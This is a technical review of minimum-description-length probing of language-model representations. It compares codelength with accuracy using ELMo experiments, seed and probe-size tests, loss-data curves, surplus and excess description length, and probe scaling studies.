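*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes the model cost as the excess loss that builds up before a network has finished learning. By this definition, a simple model is one that a network can learn from few examples, however many weights it has. The paper tests whether these costs predict what networks learn, using images of coloured handwritten digits. Colour was easy to learn but only partly reliable for predicting the label, while the digit's shape was harder to learn and more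 reliable. The predicted behaviour was that networks would rely on colour when data was scarce and switch to shape once its better predictions outweighed its extra model cost. Across this and similar set-ups, the dataset sizes at which networks switched correlated with the predicted sizes at 0.976. The networks were small and learned from images, not from a language model's representations, but the result is good evidence that the model cost measures a real property of learning.

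The total codelength is safer for ranking layers than either of its parts, because the split between data and model codelength is less certain. The final probe was trained on the same labels used to compute the data codelength, so it may have memorised some of them. If its loss on those labels were only 0.05 bits per label, layer A's data codelength would be 50 bits and its model codelength 280, but the total would still be 330.

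### The learning curve

A learning curve shows how a probe's loss falls as the number of training examples grows. Whitney and colleagues show that if Alice and Bob retrain after every label, the expected online codelength is the area under this curve from zero to *n* examples. The loss of a single probe trained on all the data is only the curve's height at *n*. In the worked example, the curves of A and B end at the same height, but B's has more area under it.

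Blocks turn the smooth curve into steps. Each of the 600 labels in the last block of the example takes 0.2 bits to encode, because the probe that encodes them has trained on only 400 labels. A probe retrained halfway through the block would probably encode the remaining labels in fewer bits. Coarse blocks therefore tend to make the code longer, and codelengths from different block schedules are not directly comparable.

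Codelengths from datasets of different sizes aren't comparable. For a dataset of *n* examples, the expected codelength is at least *n* times the uncertainty that remains about a label once its representation is known, however good the probe is. Unless that uncertainty is zero, codelength grows without limit as the dataset grows.

The order of the examples also matters, especially in small datasets, where an unlucky first block can produce a poor probe. In theory, Whitney and colleagues address this by averaging over many random datasets. In practice, Marty and colleagues averaged ten runs at each size up to 500 examples and three at each larger size, using a different random subset and seed for every run.

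### The variational code

The variational code sends the probe's weights, but at reduced precision. If a small change in a weight hardly affects the probe's predictions, most of that weight's 32 bits are unnecessary.

Alice and Bob first agree on a prior α, a probability distribution over the weights that doesn't depend on the labels. In training, Alice does not look for a single best value for each weight. She learns a second distribution, β, which usually gives every weight its own mean and spread. The codelength is

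L(variational) = KL(β‖α) − E[Σᵢ log2 p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

The first part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the codelength of the model. It is the average of log2(β/α) over weights drawn from β. It is zero if β and the prior α are the same, and it grows as β becomes narrower or moves away from α. The second part is the codelength of the data, where E stands for the average over probes with weights drawn from β.

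For example, suppose the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight whose distribution stays equal to the prior takes 0 bits to encode. A weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 takes about 3.3 bits. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises this to 6.6 bits, because each extra decimal place of precision adds another 3.3 bits.

The bits-back argument, which Hinton and van Camp introduced in 1993, explains how Alice can send a definite value for each weight using so few bits. She draws the weights at random from β, and takes the random bits she needs from another message that she wants to send Bob anyway. Once Bob has decoded the labels, he can repeat Alice's training, find β and work out which bits led her to those weights. He then has the second message too, so Alice can subtract its length from the number of bits used to send the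 weights. A wider β needs more random bits to draw from, so she can subtract more. In practice, as Voita (2020) explains in a blog post on the method, the more uncertain a weight is, the fewer bits it takes to send.

Researchers train the probe to minimise the variational codelength, which adds the divergence to the usual log loss and so discourages memorising. Blier and Ollivier trained a network this way on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. About half of the codelength was information in the weights when the network was trained on the true labels. When the labels were random, the weights ended up holding no information and the codelength settled at that of the uniform code.

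### How the probe is pruned

Voita and Titov used a method from *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* (Louizos, Ullrich and Welling, 2017) for their variational code. That paper aimed to make networks small and fast enough for devices such as phones. Its method removes whole units from a network, along with all their weights.

All the weights that carry one unit's output to the next layer are multiplied by a shared scale. The prior favours scales near zero, and training learns a mean and a variance for each scale. If the unit helps to predict the labels, the variance of its scale stays fairly small relative to the squared mean. If it doesn't, making the scale mostly noise can shorten the code. After training, the researcher computes the logarithm of the ratio of variance to squared mean for each scale, and deletes every unit for which this exceeds a threshold.

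Voita and Titov started with a probe that had 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. For part of speech on ELMo's layer 1, the pruned probe kept 664 inputs, 55 units in the first hidden layer and 35 in the second. With the control task's random tags, it kept 824, 272 and 260. Hewitt and Liang had to search for a suitable probe size by hand, but here training determines the size. Pruning takes time, so these probes trained for 200 passes through the data.

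*Minimal Random Code Learning* (2018) notes that networks stored with Bayesian Compression take up more than the theoretical length, because the method ends with one fixed set of weights and encodes them by ordinary means. This is a drawback for making small files, but it doesn't affect probing, where researchers need only the theoretical length.

### Choices left to the experimenter

Both codes require the researcher to choose a kind of probe and a way to train it. The online code also needs a block schedule, an order for the examples and a seed. In principle, Alice can try many options and tell Bob which was best. Naming one of 100 seeds or settings takes less than 7 bits, which is trivial next to 96,000. A researcher who tries more options on one layer than on another can therefore give that layer an unfair advantage while adding almost nothing to its codelength.

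The stopping rule causes a larger omission from the codelength. Voita and Titov stop training according to the loss on a separate development set, so Bob would strictly need the labels of its 40,117 words as well. With the uniform code, these would take about 220,000 bits, more than twice the reported codelength for layer 1. The extra bits are the same for every layer, so they don't change the layers' order, but the published figures overstate the compression.

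The probe's size matters most in the early blocks, where a large probe may overfit the few available examples and make confident mistakes. Blier and Ollivier saw this with a large image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes. After 1,000 examples, the network was encoding new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code, but its total codelength took 5,000 examples to catch up. Letting the sender switch to the best of several models for each block reduced the total from 45,300 to 34,600 bits. Switching between copies of the same network trained for different lengths of time worked almost as well, at 34,900 bits.

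The variational code has no blocks and doesn't depend on the order in which Alice sends the labels, but the researcher must choose the prior and the family of distributions from which β comes. Grünwald warns about this kind of choice in two-part codes generally, since the same model can have a long description under one code and a short one under another. The family matters because the ideal β is the exact posterior, the distribution that the prior and the labels together imply for the weights. The exact posterior is usually too complicated to compute, so researchers use a simpler family, often one that treats the weights as independent. The codelength grows with the distance between β and the exact posterior, so a long variational code can result from a poor approximation rather than poor representations.

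A further problem is that the log-uniform prior, one of the two that Louizos and colleagues offer, has probabilities that don't add up to a finite number. Strictly speaking, it therefore doesn't define a code, and the number of bits needed to describe the model is fixed only up to a constant. If the probes for two layers start with the same architecture, the constant is the same for both, so the difference between their codelengths is still meaningful, but the compression ratio is harder to interpret.

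### Codelength and mutual information

The mutual information between representations and labels is the amount by which knowing a representation reduces uncertainty about its label. It limits how much any code can save. Let H(y) be the entropy of the labels, the average number of bits per label that Alice would need if she knew only how common each label was. Let H(y | x) be the average number she would need if she also knew exactly how the labels depend on the representations. Blier and Ollivier give the limit as

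H(y) − E[L(y | x)] ≤ H(y) − H(y | x) = I(y; x)

where L(y | x) is the codelength per label and I(y; x) is the mutual information. The left-hand side is the saving over coding the labels alone. The limit holds on average, so a code may beat it by luck on a particular dataset.

If the two labels in the worked example are equally common, H(y) is 1 bit, so layer A saves 0.67 bits per label and layer B saves 0.57. If these figures are typical, the mutual information is at least 0.67 bits for A and at least 0.57 for B. The true value for B could still equal or exceed the true value for A.

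The comparison has to be with H(y), not with the uniform code. If 90% of the labels have one value and 10% the other, H(y) is only 0.47 bits. A probe that learned only these frequencies would reach a compression of about 2.1 on a large dataset, even though it had found no information in the layer.

Mutual information alone would be a poor way to rank layers, because it doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. Whitney and colleagues give the example of an intercepted encrypted message, which may have high mutual information with the enemy's plan even if nobody can decipher it. They also note that processing an input can never increase its mutual information with the labels, so by this measure the raw text is always at least as good as any representation computed from it. Codelength can rank the processed version higher, because a probe that needs fewer examples or less precise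 weights produces a shorter code.

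## The view that codelength should replace accuracy

Voita and Titov object that accuracy measures only how well a probe does after training, not the effort it took to get there. They argue that codelength, which measures both, gives more stable results and doesn't require a search for the right probe settings.

### Why they think accuracy falls short

Voita and Titov start from the premise that a good probing score should rate a trained model much better than an untrained one, and real labels much better than random ones.

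For the untrained model, they kept ELMo's layer 0 and replaced all the weights above it with random ones. They then probed for part of speech, using a larger set of labelled text than the Penn Treebank. On layer 1, the probe's accuracy was 95.7% for the random version and 97.8% for the trained ELMo. The codelengths were much further apart, with the online code taking 294 kilobits (294,000 bits) for the random version and 192 for the trained one.

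Zhang and Bowman had got larger differences in accuracy in 2018 by giving the probe less training data, and Hewitt and Liang had done so by making the probe smaller. Voita and Titov regard both methods as indirect ways of measuring effort. A probe can succeed with little data only if the link between representations and labels is easy to learn, and a small probe can succeed only if that link is simple. The online code is shorter when the link is easier to learn, and the variational code is shorter when the link is simpler. Voita and Titov think ease of learning and simplicity reflect the same property, which they call the strength of the regularity in the data.

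On this view, a researcher can use a large probe without tuning it, because any capacity the probe uses to memorise will make the code longer. Voita also argues against tuning itself, because if a researcher adjusts a probe until it does badly on one control task, the probe may no longer be reasonable for other tasks.

Voita and Titov add that tuning doesn't separate ELMo's layers, since layers 1 and 2 scored 97.3% and 97.0% in Hewitt and Liang's tuned setting. This argument is weaker than it looks, because those figures match Hewitt and Liang's results for an MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, one of their least selective probes. With their linear probe, which is far more selective, the layers' scores differed by 0.6 points.

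One can also argue for keeping accuracy and correcting the test data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 probing datasets and found that many test examples also appear in the training data. By their count, looking up training examples could handle 97% of the Penn Treebank's test words. They removed the examples that a lookup could solve and tested their probes again. On one task, splitting sentences into phrases, an MLP probe's accuracy fell by 10% with BERT and by 32% with a randomly weighted BERT. Accuracy fell more with the random model than with the trained one on 11 of the 17 datasets. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that codelength probes are not "inherently better".

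Their result weakens the argument from untrained models, but they did not compare layers. Harder test words might separate two good layers more clearly, since easy words hardly distinguish them. However, removing 97% of the treebank's test words would leave only about 1,600, and a ranking based on so few words would probably vary more between seeds.

### Codelengths for real and random tags

The main experiment used ELMo, the Penn Treebank and the default probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The random tags come from Hewitt and Liang's control task. The last column gives the inputs and hidden units that remained after pruning with the variational code.

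| Layer | Tags | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kilobits) | Variational code (kilobits) | Inputs and hidden units left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | real | 93.7 | 173 | 163 | 406, 33, 49 |
| 0 | random | 96.3 | 302 | 267 | 427, 214, 137 |
| 1 | real | 97.5 | 96 | 85 | 664, 55, 35 |
| 1 | random | 91.9 | 515 | 470 | 824, 272, 260 |
| 2 | real | 97.3 | 115 | 103 | 750, 75, 41 |
| 2 | random | 89.4 | 717 | 612 | 815, 308, 481 |

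For the real tags, layer 1 ranks first, layer 2 second and layer 0 last with both codes. Layer 2's codelength is about a fifth greater than layer 1's in each case.

Much of the extra codelength for random tags comes from the larger probes used to fit them, as the weights left after pruning show. On layer 1, the probe for real tags kept about 40,000 weights, slightly fewer than a linear probe has, while the probe for random tags kept about 307,000. On every layer, the probe for random tags kept roughly seven or eight times as many weights as the probe for real ones.

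At layer 0, accuracy is higher for random tags than for real ones, while the code for random tags is 1.6 to 1.75 times as long. Voita and Titov take this as a case where codelength is correct and accuracy is not. But the higher accuracy is also expected, because random tags are more predictable from layer 0. A word's random tag, like its layer-0 vector, is the same in every sentence, so a probe with enough capacity could correctly tag every word from the training set. A word's real tag can depend on the sentence. Random tags also take more effort to learn, which accuracy doesn't measure.

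Codelength does not remove the concern about word identity that led Hewitt and Liang to propose selectivity. Random tags take 515 kilobits to encode from layer 1 and 717 from layer 2, which suggests that words are easier to recognise from layer 1. This could explain some of layer 1's advantage on the real tags.

### The test with five seeds

Voita and Titov repeated the main experiment with seeds 0 to 4. By accuracy, layer 1 ranked first with seed 1, but layer 2 ranked first with seed 0. By codelength, layer 1 ranked first with all five seeds, and the layers' codelengths were well separated. They show the codelengths for individual seeds only in a chart, so it is hard to compare the variation across seeds with the gap of 18 or 19 kilobits between the layers.

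The accuracies in the main table match the seed 1 results after rounding. With seed 0, the table would have ranked layer 2 first by accuracy.

### The test with ten probe settings

Voita and Titov also measured accuracy and codelength under both codes with probes of ten sizes. The table gives accuracy as a percentage and online codelength in kilobits.

| Hidden layers × units | Layer 1 accuracy | Layer 2 accuracy | Layer 1 code | Layer 2 code | Layer 0 accuracy, real / random tags | Layer 2 code, random tags |
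|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 1,000 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 96 | 115 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 717 |
| 2 × 500 | 97.8 | 97.1 | 93 | 112 | 93.5 / 96.2 | 755 |
| 2 × 250 | 97.7 | 97.1 | 91 | 112 | 93.6 / 96.1 | 799 |
| 2 × 100 | 97.6 | 97.2 | 91 | 112 | 93.7 / 95.5 | 901 |
| 2 × 50 | 97.6 | 97.0 | 93 | 116 | 93.7 / 93.1 | 1,007 |
| 1 × 1,000 | 97.7 | 97.0 | 88 | 107 | 93.7 / 96.8 | 696 |
| 1 × 500 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 88 | 107 | 93.6 / 97.2 | 736 |
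| 1 × 250 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 87 | 109 | 93.6 / 96.6 | 795 |
| 1 × 100 | 97.6 | 97.1 | 87 | 109 | 93.7 / 95.3 | 905 |
| 1 × 50 | 97.6 | 97.2 | 90 | 114 | 93.7 / 92.7 | 1,016 |

Voita and Titov compared real tags with random tags at layer 0 in ten settings. They report that accuracy was wrong in eight settings, where the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. The exceptions are the two probes with 50 units per hidden layer, which are probably too small to memorise enough words. Codelength was right in all ten settings, as the code for random tags was always longer than the code for real tags. This comparison does not test the order of the layers.

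Accuracy ranked layers 1 and 2 as consistently as codelength did. Layer 1 was more accurate in all ten settings, and its lowest accuracy (97.5%) was above layer 2's highest (97.3%). Its online code was also shorter in all ten, at 87 to 96 kilobits compared with 107 to 116 for layer 2. The order of the two layers changed between seeds, but no change of setting in this table reversed it, so the general claim that probe settings change the results for accuracy does not extend to this ranking.

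Voita and Titov report that reversal only for the default probe, where layer 1 leads by 0.2 points. It leads by 0.4 to 0.7 points in the other nine settings. The gap between the layers changed by 0.27 points between seeds 1 and 0. If it varies about as much with the other probes, a change of that size would not reverse a lead of 0.4 points. The table can't confirm this because it has only one accuracy per layer and setting. Supporters of accuracy can still reasonably reply that the reversal came from an unlucky choice of probe.

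The results for codelength are strong on the real tags. The variational code is even steadier than the online code, at 82 to 85 kilobits for layer 1 and 99 to 103 for layer 2. These ranges don't overlap, so layer 1 would have the shorter code even if a researcher used a different one of these probes on each layer.

On the random tags, codelength depends on the probe. Layer 2's online code grows from 696 kilobits with the largest one-hidden-layer probe to 1,016 with the smallest, an increase of 46%. Small probes have less capacity to memorise the tags, so they predict them badly and the code gets longer. Within each setting, layer 0 has the shortest code and layer 2 the longest, but the order can change when layers are probed with different settings. For example, layer 1 takes 781 kilobits with two hidden layers of 50 units, more than layer 2 takes with one hidden layer of 1,000. Comparing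 layers by codelength therefore requires the same probe on all of them, especially when the labels are hard to learn.

The ten settings also cover only some of the available choices. All of them have at least one hidden layer, which excludes the linear probe, the most common kind. Voita and Titov did not vary dropout, weight decay or the amount of training data in this test, though Hewitt and Liang had found that some of these affect selectivity a good deal. There is good evidence that codelength needs no search over the width and depth of an MLP, but only on one task.

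### Has anyone repeated the seed test on transformers?

ELMo is a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time. Nearly all later language models are transformers, which process many words at once and usually have a dozen layers or more. Nobody seems to have published a study that repeated the five-seed test on a transformer and measured accuracy and codelength at each layer.

Researchers have still adopted codelength for transformers. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it partly because the results of ordinary probing depend on the probe's settings. In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) cite Voita and Titov for the claim that codelength is stable. Fayyaz's team measured online codelength on five tasks at every layer of BERT and two related models, XLNet and ELECTRA.

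Fayyaz and colleagues found some gaps between layers that were much smaller than the 20% gap between ELMo's layers 1 and 2. When the task was to name the grammatical relation between two words, XLNet's layers 4, 5 and 6 had codelengths of 80.0, 79.9 and 79.1 kilobits, so layers 4 and 5 differed by about 0.1%. When the task was to classify names of people, places and so on, ELECTRA's layers 5 to 8 all had codelengths between 31.1 and 31.6 kilobits. They report no repeated runs for these codelengths. The stability of a 20% gap on ELMo is very weak evidence that a gap of 0.1% would persist with a new seed.

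Their main conclusion is that XLNet holds most linguistic information in earlier layers than BERT does, and ELECTRA in later ones. This is safer because it rests on the codelengths of all the layers together, and some of the differences between models are large. For grammatical relations, for example, the final layer's codelength was 82 kilobits in ELECTRA, 101 in BERT and 154 in XLNet.

Small datasets make the problem worse. In *Metaphors in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Aghazadeh, Fayyaz and Yaghoobzadeh (2022) probed whether words were used literally or as metaphors. They averaged accuracy over three runs but reported a single compression figure for each model's best layer. On one dataset of verbs, with 3,838 training examples, the best layers were 4 for BERT, 6 for RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT) and 3 for ELECTRA, with compression of only 1.07 to 1.09. This saves roughly 250 to 320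 bits in total over the uniform code, so a few dozen bits could decide which layer comes first. The pattern across layers was clearer on the larger datasets, where compression mostly rose over the first three to six layers and then fell.

Sun and colleagues are more careful about repetition, averaging their codelengths over ten random reshuffles of the data. Other researchers could do the same for each layer and use the spread across reshuffles to judge whether two layers are tied.

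*Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023), which Titov co-wrote, is the nearest thing to a repetition on transformers. It probed 290 snapshots of BERT models, taken during training from five pretraining seeds, using the variational code with a linear probe on nine tasks. Each probe took a weighted average of all the layers, and the learned weights give an average depth for each task. This depth varied little between seeds, even though the probes from different seeds picked out very different directions in the models' vectors.

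This is encouraging for broad claims about depth, but a blend has one codelength for all the layers together, so it can't show whether a ranking by codelength is stable. The codelengths of van der Wal and colleagues have the same limitation. The weights can also be misleading, because Fayyaz and colleagues found that XLNet's layer-0 vectors are much shorter than those of its other layers, and a probe may give that layer a large weight just to compensate. BERT's vectors have similar lengths at every layer, so this is less of a concern for Müller-Eberstein and colleagues.

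Most existing repeated runs of probes on a fixed transformer measure accuracy. Ray Choudhury and Kalra trained each probe three times on the top layers of BERT and RoBERTa, and every accuracy was within 0.1% of the average. Variation this small can still change a ranking of layers. The default probes on ELMo were about as steady, with accuracies for seeds 0 and 1 within 0.1 points of their average for both layers, but the layers swapped ranks between the two seeds.

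## The view that every ranking depends on the amount of data and the family of probes

Voita and Titov tested codelength with five seeds and ten probe sizes, but always on the same 950,028 training words. When Whitney and colleagues varied the number of words, a different layer ranked first by codelength. They argue that a probing score always describes how well one kind of probe learns from a representation with a certain amount of data, rather than the representation alone.

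### The loss-data curve

Whitney and colleagues base their argument on the probe's learning curve, which they call the loss-data curve. It plots the average log loss on new examples, L(*n*), against the number of training examples, *n*. Online codelength is the area under this curve. The final loss, which they use in place of accuracy, is the curve's height when *n* equals the size of the dataset. If the probe is flexible enough to learn any relationship, mutual information depends on the height the curve approaches with unlimited data.

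When the loss curves of two layers cross, their ranking by final loss reverses at the crossing point. Their ranking by codelength reverses later, because the layer that started worse first has to make up for its extra loss from before the crossing.

### The parity example

Whitney and colleagues show this with an invented task. Each input is a string of *d* random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits at certain hidden positions are 1. One representation is a single bit that usually matches the label but is wrong with probability α. The other is the raw string of bits.

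Suppose *d* is 100 and α is 0.1. A probe on the noisy bit can copy it and be right 90% of the time from the start, with a log loss of 0.47 bits per label, but more data will never improve on that. With the raw string, every example gives one equation about which positions affect the label. A learner that solves these equations guesses, at 1 bit per label, until it has about 100 independent ones, and then makes no mistakes.

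| Examples | Final loss, noisy bit | Final loss, raw string | Codelength, noisy bit | Codelength, raw string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.47 bits | 1 bit | 23 bits | 50 bits |
| 150 | 0.47 bits | 0 bits | 70 bits | 100 bits |
| 300 | 0.47 bits | 0 bits | 141 bits | 100 bits |

The raw string takes the lead at about 100 examples by final loss, but not until about 213 by codelength. Between those sizes the two scores give different rankings, even though neither measurement is wrong.

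The ranking also depends on the family of probes. If the label depends on at least two positions, a linear probe on the raw string does no better than chance with any amount of data, so a researcher who used only linear probes would always rank the noisy bit first.

### ELMo's layers with 461 words and with 474,838

Whitney and colleagues then ran the part-of-speech task on ELMo, using Voita and Titov's code and the default probe, which has two hidden layers. They estimated each curve from about ten dataset sizes and four seeds. Each seed determined both the probe's starting weights and the random sample of words. Losses are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

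| Training words | Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Final loss per word | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 461 | Codelength | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | Final loss per word | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 474,838 | Codelength | 92,403 | 52,648 | 65,469 |

Layer 0 ranks first by codelength with 461 words of data and last with 474,838. A likely reason is that a word's layer-0 vector is the same in every sentence, so a probe can quickly learn the usual tags of common words. The other layers also encode context, which helps with the harder words, but the probe needs more examples to use it.

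Whitney and colleagues conclude that the best representation changes with dataset size, whether judged by final loss or by codelength. In their ELMo results, it changes only when judged by codelength. Layer 1 has the lowest final loss at both sizes, although with 461 words its loss is only 0.01 nats below layer 0's, and they report no spread between seeds.

Layers 1 and 2, the pair that changed places in Voita and Titov's seed test, keep their order at both dataset sizes and by both measures. The gap between their codelengths is under 1% with 461 words and 24% with 474,838. The experiment therefore suggests that rankings from small datasets can be unreliable, but it doesn't contradict Voita and Titov's claim about those two layers. The smaller dataset is only about 20 sentences of the treebank. Nobody needs to rank layers on so little English text, but probing studies on rarer phenomena do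 use a few thousand examples or fewer.

The order changed more on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Whitney and colleagues compared the raw pixels, a layer from a network trained on CIFAR-10 images, and an eight-number summary from an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and rebuild images). With 60 images, the autoencoder's summary ranked first by both final loss and codelength. With 31,936 images, the CIFAR-10 network ranked first by both, and the autoencoder's summary had the highest final loss of the three.

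### Choosing a target loss instead of a dataset size

Whitney and colleagues propose two measures that do not depend on the size of the dataset, provided it is large enough. The researcher first chooses a target loss, ε, that counts as solving the task. The ε sample complexity is the smallest number of examples with which the probe reaches the target:

εSC = min { *n* : L(*n*) ≤ ε }

Surplus description length is the total loss above the target that the probe incurs on the way there:

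SDL = Σᵢ max(0, L(*i*) − ε), summed over *i* = 1, 2, 3, …

On the graph, ε is a horizontal line. The sample complexity is the point at which the curve meets the line, and the surplus description length is the area between them. Once the curve drops below the line and stays there, more data changes neither value.

If the data runs out before the curve reaches the line, the researcher knows only that the true value is larger than the one measured so far. Both measures then give a lower bound instead of a score. These are the results for ELMo with a target of 0.1 nats per word:

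| Words available | Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Surplus description length (nats) | > 479 | > 529 | > 562 |
| 461 | ε sample complexity (words) | > 461 | > 461 | > 461 |
| 474,838 | Surplus description length (nats) | > 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| 474,838 | ε sample complexity (words) | > 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

With 461 words, there are only lower bounds, so the layers can't be ranked. This seems right, since the best probe still had a loss of 0.74 nats. With 474,838 words, layer 1 ranks first and layer 2 second. Layer 0 must be last because its lower bound is above the other two layers' values.

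The individual numbers are less reliable than the order. Each sample complexity is the first dataset size tried at which the loss was below 0.1, and the two sizes in the table differ by a factor of two. Layer 2 only just reached the target, with a final loss of 0.09. The formal version of the method, which comes with a proof, requires the loss to fall to half the target before an estimate counts as complete.

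The surplus description lengths are also inconsistent with the codelengths. By definition, the surplus can't be smaller than the codelength minus *n* times ε, which is about 5,200 nats for layer 1 and 18,000 for layer 2. Whitney and colleagues may have used different dataset sizes for the two measures. The layers rank in the same order either way.

A harder problem is choosing ε. In the parity example, the noisy bit ranks first for any target above 0.47 bits and can never reach a lower one, so the order depends on the target. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs of the full dataset and using its loss as the target. They also recommend that the field agree on benchmarks with a fixed task, target and probing method. An engineer can base the target on what the application needs, but someone who wants to know where a model encodes parts of speech has no such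 requirement, so the choice is more arbitrary. It is at least explicit, whereas the size of a dataset often depends on how much data someone had already labelled.

Whitney and colleagues accept that final loss may be the right measure if no more data will ever be available. For example, a company that has 2,000 labels and wants a probe this week should pick the layer that works best with 2,000 labels.

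### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, adapt this idea to fine-tuning, the further training of a whole language model on a task. They want to tell whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one. Their measure is

EDL = codelength − *n* × (test loss of the final model)

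They present excess description length as a practical form of surplus description length. The basic version of surplus description length subtracts the lowest loss that any model of the same kind could reach, which is usually unknown. Excess description length instead subtracts the trained model's test loss, which can be measured. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because Whitney and colleagues had already dealt with the problem by letting the researcher set ε. But excess description length gives a value for a dataset of any size, even when the model never reaches a useful loss.

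It also avoids the memorisation problem in Voita and Titov's split between data and model codelength, because Donoway and colleagues measure the final loss on new examples. They prove that the expected excess is zero when the labels are random.

Excess description length would be a poor score for ranking layers, and Donoway and colleagues don't propose it as one. In the ELMo results at 474,838 words, subtracting *n* times the final loss from each codelength gives an excess of roughly 11,700 nats for layer 0, 14,700 for layer 1 and 22,700 for layer 2, each uncertain by about 2,400 because the published losses are rounded. Layer 0 probably has the smallest excess, yet its final loss is twice that of layer 1. A small excess can mean either that the task was easy to learn from a layer or that the probe never learned much from it.

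Donoway and colleagues also show that the value depends on the training algorithm. A higher learning rate might produce a better final model but worse early predictions, which lengthen the code. They regard this as a real difference in how efficiently algorithms learn, and advise keeping the algorithm fixed in any comparison.

### When the order changes with more labels

In *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023) explain why curves cross by splitting a probe's error into parts. Two of these matter most in practice. Usability error remains even when the probe has plenty of labels, because the representation doesn't separate the classes in a way the probe can use. Probe generalisation error is the extra error from training on a limited number of labels. A representation with low usability error and high probe generalisation error will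 do badly with few labels and well with many.

Dubois and colleagues tested 169 image models with linear probes on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. With all the training labels, the model SwAV reached 76% accuracy and MSN reached 74%. With three labelled images per class, SwAV fell to 37% and MSN only to 63%. They also fitted a formula that predicts accuracy at other dataset sizes from the error components, and it explained 94% of the variation in held-out settings.

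These were separate models, often with different architectures and vector sizes. The number of dimensions was one of the design choices that involved a trade-off between usability and generalisation. Layers of one model usually have vectors of the same size, so their curves may cross less often. Eger and colleagues found that rankings at different training sizes were mostly similar even for separate sentence encoders.

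The largest recent study of probe learning curves is by Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They trained probes to detect false statements, harmful requests and similar content in 20 language models, with between 32 and one million labels. Their measure of error is 1 − AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing. For one of their two probe types, the error for a given model roughly follows the formula

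E(*D*) = F + (0.5 − F) × D₀ / (*D* + D₀)

where *D* is the number of labels, F is the error the probe approaches with unlimited labels, and D₀ is the number of labels that takes it halfway there from chance.

The formula gives the point where two curves cross. Suppose one layer has F = 0.10 and D₀ = 1,000, and another has F = 0.15 and D₀ = 200. The second layer is better with fewer than 5,400 labels, and the first is better with more. If one layer had both the lower F and the lower D₀, it would be better at every size. Wu and Wei found this pattern across model sizes. On true and false statements, larger Qwen2.5 models generally had a lower final error and reached it with fewer labels. D₀ was 8,200 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 240 for the 72-billion-parameter model. A ranking can therefore hold for any amount of data, but showing that it does requires a curve of error against the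 number of labels.

The choice of token positions did depend on the number of labels. A language model has a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), and a probe can read the last vector alone or combine several. Wu and Wei compared the last token with a learned weighting of the last 64, reading from one layer in each of three Qwen2.5 models.

| Model size | Error with 100 labels | Learned weighting leads from | Error with 10,000 labels |
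|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | last token lower by 0.028 | 3,162 labels | learned weighting lower by 0.046 |
| 7 billion | last token lower by 0.057 | 1,000 labels | learned weighting lower by 0.040 |
| 32 billion | last token lower by 0.065 | 316 labels | learned weighting lower by 0.025 |

The best type of probe also changed as the number of labels grew, from a linear probe on the last token of one layer to a probe that read every token at every layer. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the second probe overtook the first at about 9,100 labels, close to the 9,300 that Wu and Wei had predicted from smaller models in the same family. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found a similar switch with far fewer labels. A probe restricted to three directions in the vectors beat ordinary logistic regression with up to 200 labels, but logistic regression was ahead from 500.

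None of this shows whether the best layer also changes. Wu and Wei compared every layer only at 100,000 labels, where the best one was 64% to 80% of the way through the model at all seven Qwen2.5 sizes. Repeating that comparison at 100 and 1,000 labels would test this directly. Researchers who use the online code could run a version of this test with almost no extra computation, since they already train a probe on each layer at about ten dataset sizes and could publish the loss at each size.

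### Rankings relative to a family of probes

Whitney and colleagues admit that their measures still depend on the probe. Each loss-data curve is computed with a particular probing algorithm, which includes the probe's architecture and other settings, and a different algorithm would give a different curve. They suggest that future work could combine several algorithms, for example by switching between them as the amount of data grows or by putting a Bayesian prior over them.

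More data can't solve this problem. Xu and colleagues put the point formally in 2020 with the idea of usable information. For a family of probes V, let H_V(y | x) be the lowest expected log loss that any probe in the family can reach when it sees the representation *x*, and let H_V(y) be the lowest it can reach without seeing *x*. The usable information is

I_V(x → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | x)

Usable information corresponds to the level that the loss-data curve approaches with unlimited data, if training finds the best probe in the family. In the parity example, the raw string has 1 bit of usable information for a family that can solve the equations and none for linear probes. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when a model processes its input, so later layers can have more of it than earlier ones.

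Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, found that changing the probe family could reverse a comparison. The study used models that turn a sentence into an animation of a moving person. The models start from random noise and remove it in steps, and at each step they compute an estimate of the finished movement from their internal layers. Ghorbani asked whether the layers hold information about the physics of the movement that the estimate lacks.

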